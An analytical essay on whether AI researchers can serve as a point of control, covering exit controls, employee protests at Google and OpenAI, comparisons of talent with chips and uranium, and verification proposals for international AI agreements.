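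Li expected elite researchers and founders to keep enough money and contacts to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. American visa policy tends to have that effect. China's exit controls do the reverse, because they restrict founders and leading engineers but not unknown students. The most obvious way to evade them is to leave before the government takes notice, and a talented 22-year-old who hopes for an international career now has a reason to do so, as Bloomberg also concluded. A Chinese researcher in California has a similar reason not to go home, since returning to a senior job at DeepSeek could mean needing permission for every later trip abroad.

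The size of this effect is unknown. The family restrictions are only about two months old, and no one has yet surveyed Chinese AI students on whether the rules have changed their plans. Departures by young researchers would also take years to show up in data on conference authors. For now China has kept the people who run its leading laboratories, but the restrictions may later leave it with fewer successors and returning emigrants.

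Exit controls do not reassure American officials. When a well-known Chinese engineer stops coming to conferences, the United States cannot tell from his absence whether he is training a more powerful model or working for the army. If anything, foreigners know less than before, because they used to learn something about Chinese laboratories by meeting the people who worked there. China likewise learns less about American laboratories when they shut out Chinese colleagues.

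Exit controls could in principle help with one international problem, the spread of skill to third countries. If the United States and China both feared that another state would hire their researchers to build dangerous systems, each could promise to keep its own researchers from going there. Western governments had a similar aim in the 1990s when they paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home. But each government would have to trust the other's account of who was on its list and whom it had allowed to leave. The promise also would not limit what researchers did at home, where both countries already had their most capable laboratories.

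## Scarce researchers as a check on their own employers

Researchers can also withhold their talent without any government's help. Those who would be hard to replace can refuse to work on a project, threaten to resign, or agree to stay only if management changes course. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to meet demand. Belfield (2020) opened *Activism by the AI Community* with this remark and asked when such pressure succeeds.

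### What makes a threat to quit work

An employer will usually give in to its staff if losing them would do more harm. The harm of losing them depends on how hard they are to replace. Belfield argued that AI laboratories had trouble finding substitutes and could not run with only a few staff, so they would struggle to outlast a dispute. A company that sells to the public also risks its customers taking the employees' side. Belfield thought this made Google easier to pressure than Palantir, a software company that relies on a few large clients.

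The employer must also believe that people will leave, which depends on their outside offers. When Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025, anyone with such an offer could credibly threaten to leave, including people who had no wish to work at Meta. Rival offers are less useful to someone who objects to a practice common across the industry. A researcher who refuses military work gains little by moving to a competitor with the same military contract.

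Visas can make the threat to resign much weaker. An American H-1B visa depends on a job with a particular employer, and a foreign researcher who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous researcher with several offers can manage this easily, but a junior engineer waiting for a green card has good reason to keep quiet, especially if her family's visas depend on hers. Zwetsloot and colleagues accordingly listed bargaining power among the things that researchers' migration choices would shape.

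Most researchers also need colleagues to act with them, since a company as large as Google can survive losing one engineer. Each person would rather let somebody else take the risk, so petitions help by showing how many others agree. Belfield thought AI researchers coordinated well because they attended the same conferences and shared a culture. But few belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving.

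Finally, the staff need a demand that management can meet. Management can cancel a contract with one decision, but if staff ask it only to behave ethically, neither side can be sure what would count as agreement. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's collaboration with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons, a small concession that ended the boycott.

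### Project Maven

Google's work for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018. Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Belfield put the number of employees who signed in April at 3,000, and by May it had reached nearly 4,000, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). More than 1,000 AI researchers supported them in a separate letter, according to the Software Ethics Casebook. About a dozen employees resigned, in the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision.

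Google gave way. It kept the existing contract but announced that it would not seek another when it expired in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. In June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

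Google executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to bring in $250 million a year. Suppose that losing an employee cost Google $1 million, an invented figure. The dozen who resigned would have cost it $12 million, far less than the revenue it expected. If managers feared that 5% of the 4,000 signatories would also leave, they faced losing 200 people and $200 million. The resignations probably mattered mostly as a sign that more people might leave. Google also had to consider its reputation, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered.

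The protest did not stop Maven. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Palantir eventually supplied the main software. By Belfield's reasoning, the work had moved to a company that was harder for its staff and the public to influence.

Google's staff had to fight again after winning once. In August 2018 they learned that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Two employees complained that opposing one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025, Google removed its promise on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

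### The 2018 weapons pledge

A month after Google published its principles, AI researchers signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* committed signatories to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), more than 160 companies and organisations signed, including DeepMind, along with 2,400 individuals, among them Hassabis.

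The pledge could help researchers coordinate, since anyone who refused such work would know that many respected colleagues had promised to do the same. But it covered a minority of the field. Element AI counted 22,400 authors at leading AI conferences that year, and the pledge's individual signatories made up at most about 11% of them. A government that wanted autonomous weapons could still have approached some 20,000 others. The pledge also had no means of enforcement and let each signatory decide what counted as "support".

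### The staff revolt at OpenAI

Employees used this power most successfully at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had told them it had jobs for everyone. The board agreed to Altman's return on 21 November, and most of its members left.

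Conditions were nearly ideal for the staff. Almost everyone took part, a single outside offer covered them all, and the board could meet their main demand immediately. If the board had refused, it might have been left in charge of a leading AI company with a few dozen employees.

The episode weakens the hope that researchers will restrain their employers. Scarce researchers can get what they want from an employer, but they may not want more caution. OpenAI's non-profit board existed to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, and it was the only body with the formal power to overrule Altman. The staff used their leverage to defeat the board. Many of them also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares.

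### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Coordinating across rival companies was a sensible response to Maven, where one company's withdrawal had simply made room for others.

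OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee, resigned in March and wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, 2026). Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Staff and customers had some influence on the terms, but OpenAI still worked for the Pentagon.

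Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to use scarcity more deliberately. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about ten people who were very hard to replace, or even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini models, who had signed the 2018 pledge. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to act and lined up senior employees to back him. He also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules so that Dean would have something specific to demand.

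Dean publicly signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, but Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave over Google's own negotiations. More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and Turner resigned.

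That summer Dean left as well, to launch a startup with three colleagues. In a news report quoted in Turner's essay, he said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. Nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. Turner seems to have been right that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, but Turner's plan did not test whether a threat from Dean would have changed the contract. It showed how much such a plan depends on one person's wishes. Turner's account is also one-sided, and he concedes that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations.

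The 2018 protest still had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the legal brief made them worry it might withdraw again. By making their employer look unreliable, staff may deter a customer years later, though in this case the Pentagon signed within weeks.

The deal also exposed the weakness of the pledge. Turner argued that signatories who stayed at Google were breaking it, because they were building AI for a military that wanted autonomous weapons and Google had given up its power to forbid that use. A signatory could reply that failing to prohibit a weapon is different from supporting one, and could cite the contract's wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording did not bind the Pentagon.

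### Why Google did not give way again

The open letter against Google's deal gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, although Google's workforce had more than doubled. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that companies now hoped AI could replace engineers. She added that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff still did not know about the deal, and some did not know about the letter, because Google had said so little internally.

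Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. In 2018 it risked losing a contract and its prospects of more military work, but by 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. Even if staff had been as hard to replace as before, they would have had to threaten far more damage to change the decision. Google has kept some discretion. Turner notes that it stopped bidding for one drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

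Some DeepMind staff in London sought to unionize, a more durable form of coordination. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members among them who voted backed a bid for recognition, though the wider workforce had not voted. They wanted Google to restore its weapons promise, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Such refusals would stop a project only if too few colleagues were willing to take over.

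Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government arbitration body to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Even if the unions win, they might not gain a say in which contracts the company takes, because DeepMind's position is that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

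Individual resignations have continued. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. She also publicised a clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is looking to amend the clause, according to Steinhorn, whose publisher campaigns for workers. That would make it easier for others to speak, but the military contracts remain in place.

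### One company at a time

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose the staff of each company independently had a 90% chance of stopping its deal, which is far higher than their real chance. All eight companies would refuse with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, leaving the Pentagon about a 57% chance of finding at least one supplier. Joint letters could improve the staff's odds by making refusals more likely to coincide, but a company whose staff support military work has no reason to join in.

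Belfield described AI employees as possible "veto players", whose agreement governments and managers both needed before leading companies could work on autonomous weapons. This description fitted Google in 2018 fairly well. But a company needs only enough capable people to do the work, not every employee's agreement. When objectors resign, the remaining employees are on average more willing to do it, and the company can hire replacements who knew about its military contracts when they applied.

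Researchers' leverage also varies between countries, and is strongest where they can organise openly, talk to journalists and take a job elsewhere. A leading engineer at DeepSeek might still get an offer from another Chinese company, but if she needs official permission to travel, she cannot credibly threaten to leave for London.

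## Why talent could not anchor international control

Arguments against basing an international agreement on researchers mostly appeared in passing, in work that compared inputs to AI and recommended controlling compute instead. Several writers gave talent no more than a sentence. Their conclusion still holds up when we compare researchers with chips and uranium in more detail. But later treaty proposals give people a different role, as witnesses who might reveal a violation.

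### From one sentence to four tests

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected projects that people at GovAI hoped somebody would take on. In the part on compute, Markus Anderljung wrote that compute "seems more easily governable than other inputs to AI systems (talent, ideas, data)". He argued that computing hardware is easier to detect because it uses energy and takes up space, and easier to monitor because its supply chain is very concentrated. He did not discuss what would make talent hard to govern.

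Later in 2021, Lennart Heim cited this judgment in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts. He wrote that compute might be more governable than talent, ideas and data because the hardware needs physical space (often a building the size of a football field), water for cooling and massive amounts of energy, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. Heim called the work exploratory and said he had spent about 300 hours on it.

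He also gave a more political reason for starting with compute. The people he had talked to in AI governance broadly agreed that less cautious developers should have restricted access to it. He found no clear agreement on goals in other parts of the field. Talent had this problem too, since many of the people studying it wanted their own country to have more of it.

Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua gave talent slightly more attention in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Their subject was competition law, where a regulator may have to measure a company's market power and then break the company up. They argued that talent is difficult to measure or compare between companies, and awkward to redistribute. If a regulator orders a company to sell a data centre to a rival, the chips stay in the building, but researchers ordered to move to a rival can resign, a problem that Belfield and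 Hua called "flight risk". They did not discuss treaties, but an international body that tried to assign researchers to approved projects would face the same problem.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues turned these scattered reasons into four tests. An input is easier to govern if authorities can detect it, measure it, and exclude particular people from using it, and if only a few suppliers produce it. The paper mainly compares compute with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. It covers talent in one paragraph and one column of a chart that rates each input.

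| Test | Compute | Talent | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, talent does at least as well as data and algorithms on every test except quantifiability. The ratings are broad judgments, so small differences mean little. Still, they suggest that talent was a plausible second choice, and that compute was the first choice because it was much better.

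The United States had already begun to restrict compute by the time this paper appeared. In October 2022 it banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and tightened controls on the equipment and software used to make them. Sastry and colleagues say such controls are meant to slow rivals' technological progress. Although the policy sought national advantage, it showed that a government could restrict chips at short notice.

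### Uranium, chips and people

The four tests also work for fissile material, so they can compare all three.

| Test | Fissile material | AI chips | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Usually, because production needs industrial plants | Large data centres, yes; small clusters, often not | They can find the people, but not easily what they are working on |
| Can an authority withhold it? | Yes, by guarding or removing it | Yes, by refusing to sell chips or switching them off | Only by restricting the person, and not after she has taught others |
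| Can inspectors measure it? | In kilograms | By number and performance | There is no agreed unit |
| Do only a few suppliers produce it? | Yes | Yes, at several steps | No, many universities and companies train them |

Researchers can be easier to find than chips because they publish under their own names, but what they are working on is harder to discover. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting storage, networking and cooling. Thinking about a new training method takes no extra electricity, so power use cannot reveal it.

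A researcher will eventually need chips to test a new idea, but perhaps not many. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, relays an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so a project trying to advance the frontier would probably have to use more chips and become easier to notice.

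Civilian and military AI research also look alike. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and enrichment well above what the declared purpose requires is evidence of cheating. There is no comparable measurement for a researcher's work. A more efficient way to train models could improve a medical chatbot or a system that selects targets, and the person who invented it may not know which use her employer intends. Chips share this weakness, since the same data centre can serve a hospital or an army, but inspectors can at least limit how much computing goes into one model.

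Withholding skill is difficult because people can share it without losing it. A researcher who teaches ten students still knows everything she taught them, whereas computing time that one developer uses is unavailable to anyone else. Sharing also undermines the accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on. They expect the closing stock of plutonium to equal the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments, because a store of plutonium cannot grow on its own. Suppose a country starts the year with 500 people who could lead work on the most advanced models, another 20 arrive, and 18 leave. The same sum gives 502, but inspectors could count 560 without anyone having been smuggled in, because 58 engineers and students may have learned the work from their colleagues.

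New researchers also arrive from outside the field. A doctorate takes years, as does building a factory for advanced chips, which costs around $10 billion according to Verfassungsblog. But the factory also needs lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and governments can pressure ASML not to sell. No company has similar control over the supply of researchers. A country can expand its own universities, or retrain physicists and programmers in less time than a doctorate takes. The number of authors at NeurIPS grew more than sixfold between 2018 and 2025, so a treaty's register of researchers from 2018 would have missed most of the people who mattered seven years later.

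Researchers also move between countries. About a tenth of people who earn American science and engineering doctorates leave within five years. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the two governments would have to keep track of them in countries that had not signed it. They could agree not to sell chips to those countries, but they would need exit controls like China's to stop researchers from moving there.

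Talent's greatest weakness as a control point is that it is hard to measure. Nuclear inspectors plan around a significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium, but nobody knows the equivalent number of researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 has only 199 listed authors. Companies define contributors differently, but even as rough estimates, these figures would leave inspectors unsure whether to worry about 200 missing people or 1,000.

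Counting researchers would also ignore differences in ability. Sastry and colleagues mention citation counts and the h-index, a score based on how many papers a scientist has written and how often others cite them. These measures favour older researchers and vary between fields.

Researchers are fairly concentrated by country, but not in a way that helps an inspectorate. More than half of the authors at NeurIPS 2025 had first degrees from China, but they studied at many universities, which teach machine learning to far more people than will ever work on an advanced model. Advanced chips depend on far fewer organisations. In 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

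Even so, chips are much harder to account for than plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts production at 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill several large data centres. The paper also finds that a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s would be hard to conceal, which helps an inspector who cares mainly about the biggest projects. An inspector tracking researchers would have no comparable reassurance, because the most important project need not employ the most people.

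### The rights of the people under watch

An inspector can seal a room full of chips for ten years, but confining a researcher that way would be imprisonment. Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association "rightly" limit the governance of talent. The exceptions they mention, such as paying for education and granting or refusing visas, are mostly government decisions about people who have applied for something.

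Governing compute can also threaten liberty. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that it could expose private data and strengthen authoritarian governments, so they want to exempt small-scale computing. This exemption protects most people from monitoring, because few own thousands of AI chips. A regime that monitored researchers could exempt beginners, but it would still have to examine every other researcher's career, contacts and perhaps messages.

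A treaty would let foreign governments monitor researchers too. If American and Chinese officials could interview the other country's best AI researchers every year, they would learn who was unhappy at work and might be open to a job offer. Each government would have good reason to suspect the other of using inspections to recruit. A list of the most important researchers would also be valuable to spies, even if officials learned nothing from the interviews.

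### One alarm in twelve

A system for monitoring researchers could be fairly accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a treaty body watches 20,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on a hidden project. The system looks for signs such as an unexplained change of job or a sudden end to publications. It flags 90% of the people on the hidden project and 5% of everyone else.

That gives 90 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,900 researchers, or 995 people, so only about one flag in twelve is right. All of these figures are illustrative, though a total of 20,000 fits Scher's estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people do research relevant to the most advanced AI.

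A smaller project would be harder to find. With 20 people on it, the system would make 18 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about one flag in 57 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct in the original example, the system could wrongly flag only 90 of the 19,900 researchers outside the project, or less than 0.5%. In a given year, far more than 0.5% of researchers take parental leave, fall ill, join a secretive startup or lose interest in publishing.

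False alarms do more harm when they concern people. Inspectors who visit a suspicious warehouse and find an ordinary business lose only an afternoon. A researcher under suspicion may have to explain herself to foreign officials and then to her own government, which may start to doubt her loyalty. The China Initiative showed that investigations can frighten the colleagues of those investigated, even when those colleagues have done nothing wrong. False alarms would also hurt the treaty, because a government hiding a real project could point to the 995 mistakes and dismiss the other 90 flags as false alarms too.

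### How monitoring could do better

The treaty body could improve these odds by watching fewer people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon laboratory working on AGI, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. Suppose the treaty body watches only 500 top researchers, and a hidden project has recruited 20 of them. With the same error rates, it would correctly flag 18 of the recruits and wrongly flag 24 other researchers. About three in seven flags would be right, and the body could interview all 42 people.

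Tracking a list of 500 leading researchers can reveal a hidden project only if the project needs somebody on the list. A government that knew the list, or could guess it, might leave those 500 people in their public jobs and recruit the next 500. The second group might be slower, but nuclear history gives little reason to think they would fail, since most of the staff at Los Alamos were not famous physicists.

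It can also be informative when researchers stop publishing, as it was for Georgy Flerov in 1942 and as Nick Bostrom thought it might be for intelligence agencies watching AI researchers. One person may stop because they had a child, but ten former co-authors who all stop in the same month are more likely to be working on something together. AI companies have since weakened this signal by keeping their best methods secret, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether someone who stops publishing has joined a government project or taken a job at a private laboratory.

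Another way to reduce false alarms is to follow each one with a different kind of check. Suppose inspectors interview all 1,085 people flagged in the original example, and the interviews have the same error rates as the monitoring. They would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and wrongly confirm about 50 of the 995 false ones, so just over 60% of the people still under suspicion would have been flagged correctly. That assumes the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, but a government that coached its researchers to keep publishing would probably coach them for interviews as well.

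### Researchers as witnesses

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements use people to check compliance with rules about machines and research, but none limits how many researchers a country may have.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI, which by then was campaigning for limits on AI development. They expected whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and pointed out that governments had long experience with both. Witnesses can also reveal many kinds of cheating, from secret models to false reports about chip production. Most of the other methods in the paper needed years of technical work before anyone could use them.

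Baker and colleagues described a similar mix, with six largely separate ways to check how an organisation uses thousands of AI chips over several months.

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it has run |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signs of activity |
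| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations by accident or through inconsistent answers |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking |

The last three methods all depend partly on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. Suppose each of GPT-4's 287 listed contributors had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. For a team of 20, it is only 18%. Real decisions are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and punish the first person who talks. Baker and colleagues therefore call the reliability of these methods unclear.

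They suggested ways to improve it. An employer could let its staff see, in confidence, some of what it had told the inspectors, so that anyone who knew the truth would notice a lie. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for managers to isolate a possible whistleblower. Rewards could also help. Scher mentions a programme at the American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

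Witnesses can also make the technical checks more reliable. A state that wanted to disable the monitoring in its chips would need engineers to find a weakness, and perhaps others to alter a design or tamper with the hardware. Any of them could expose the plan, including people who had never trained a model. A register of elite researchers would leave out the data centre builders and suppliers who, according to Baker and colleagues, could also report some violations.

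Writers disagree about how far to go in questioning people. Better lie detectors would make interviews much more useful. Scher suggests that governments sponsor research on them, but notes that scientists have not shown existing polygraph tests to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such technology because governments could abuse it. Anderljung and Carlier's 2021 list already included a project on whether "mind reading technology" would do more good than harm. A reliable lie detector would make talent more useful as a control point than any better count of researchers would, but it would also strengthen police states.

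### The MIRI draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft treaty terms. It proposed a worldwide cap on compute to stop dangerous AI development, and borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI published a much fuller draft, which combined limits on compute with limits on research.

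"An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" proposes that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

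The draft restricts research because better methods would gradually make the limits on chips ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take a ninth as many in two years, which would cut the training time on sixteen H100s from about two years to about 81 days. A major discovery could reduce the computing needed even more at once. An agreement that relied on chips alone would therefore have to keep lowering its limits until they covered ordinary home computers.

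Under the draft, signatories would have to prohibit research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing such work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. The ban on teaching is meant to stop skills from spreading through classrooms, which a limit on the movement of researchers would not prevent. It would also require someone to decide which machine learning lectures are too general to allow.

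American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on the banned subjects or were working on closely related ones. The interviewee's own government could watch to prevent misconduct. Inspectors would also track where these people worked and place auditors inside organisations that seemed especially risky. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for tracking employment, the Moscow centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. They suggest that payments might again help keep experts away from forbidden work.

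Scher and colleagues admit that the number of people to watch depends on how the group is defined. They put the group critical to advanced AI in the hundreds, and the technical staff of leading AI companies at about 5,000. Top AI conferences have around 70,000 attendees, the main chip companies have about a million employees, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI may be in the tens of millions. They think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the top researchers. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI without being detected.

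Governments would be barred from enforcing secrecy agreements against whistleblowers or restricting their movements in retaliation, and would have to offer them and their families asylum. This would be hard to reconcile with China's present exit controls, because a family that already needs permission to travel could not easily reach a country that offered it asylum. If a treaty relied on witnesses, governments would probably have to relax such controls before other parties could trust what researchers said.

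A whistleblower's tip could lead to an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. The coalition's council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Under the text as written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors limited to 20 visits a year in each country could not follow up a thousand false alarms, so they would need much better evidence than a list of people who had stopped publishing.

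Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers, which might have to last for decades. They reply that a superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more dangerously. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is remote that foreign officials should interview scientists about their work.

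### When fewer people are needed

Scher's June 2026 paper examined the research limits in more detail and listed 28 ways to support them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies looked most promising for finding secret projects. For known laboratories, Scher preferred automated checks, such as AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations. More intrusive ideas included sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure offices that banned phones. Scher warned that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

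The law might reduce research more than monitoring would. Scher guesses that once this research became a crime, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, a field of 20,000 would still have between 200 and 2,000. Even the lower figure matches the DeepSeek-V3 paper, which had 199 authors, although people working illegally, scattered around the world and without large clusters, would achieve much less than one well-equipped company.

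AI that does research would make people less useful for detecting secret projects. For now, a secret project generally needs both experts and chips, so inspectors can look for either. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only chips. Someone could copy these systems at almost no cost, and they would have no careers or publication records for an intelligence agency to follow. Monitoring them would at least raise fewer objections than monitoring people.

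Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could have that training removed, but it would need people to do this, and one of them might disclose it.
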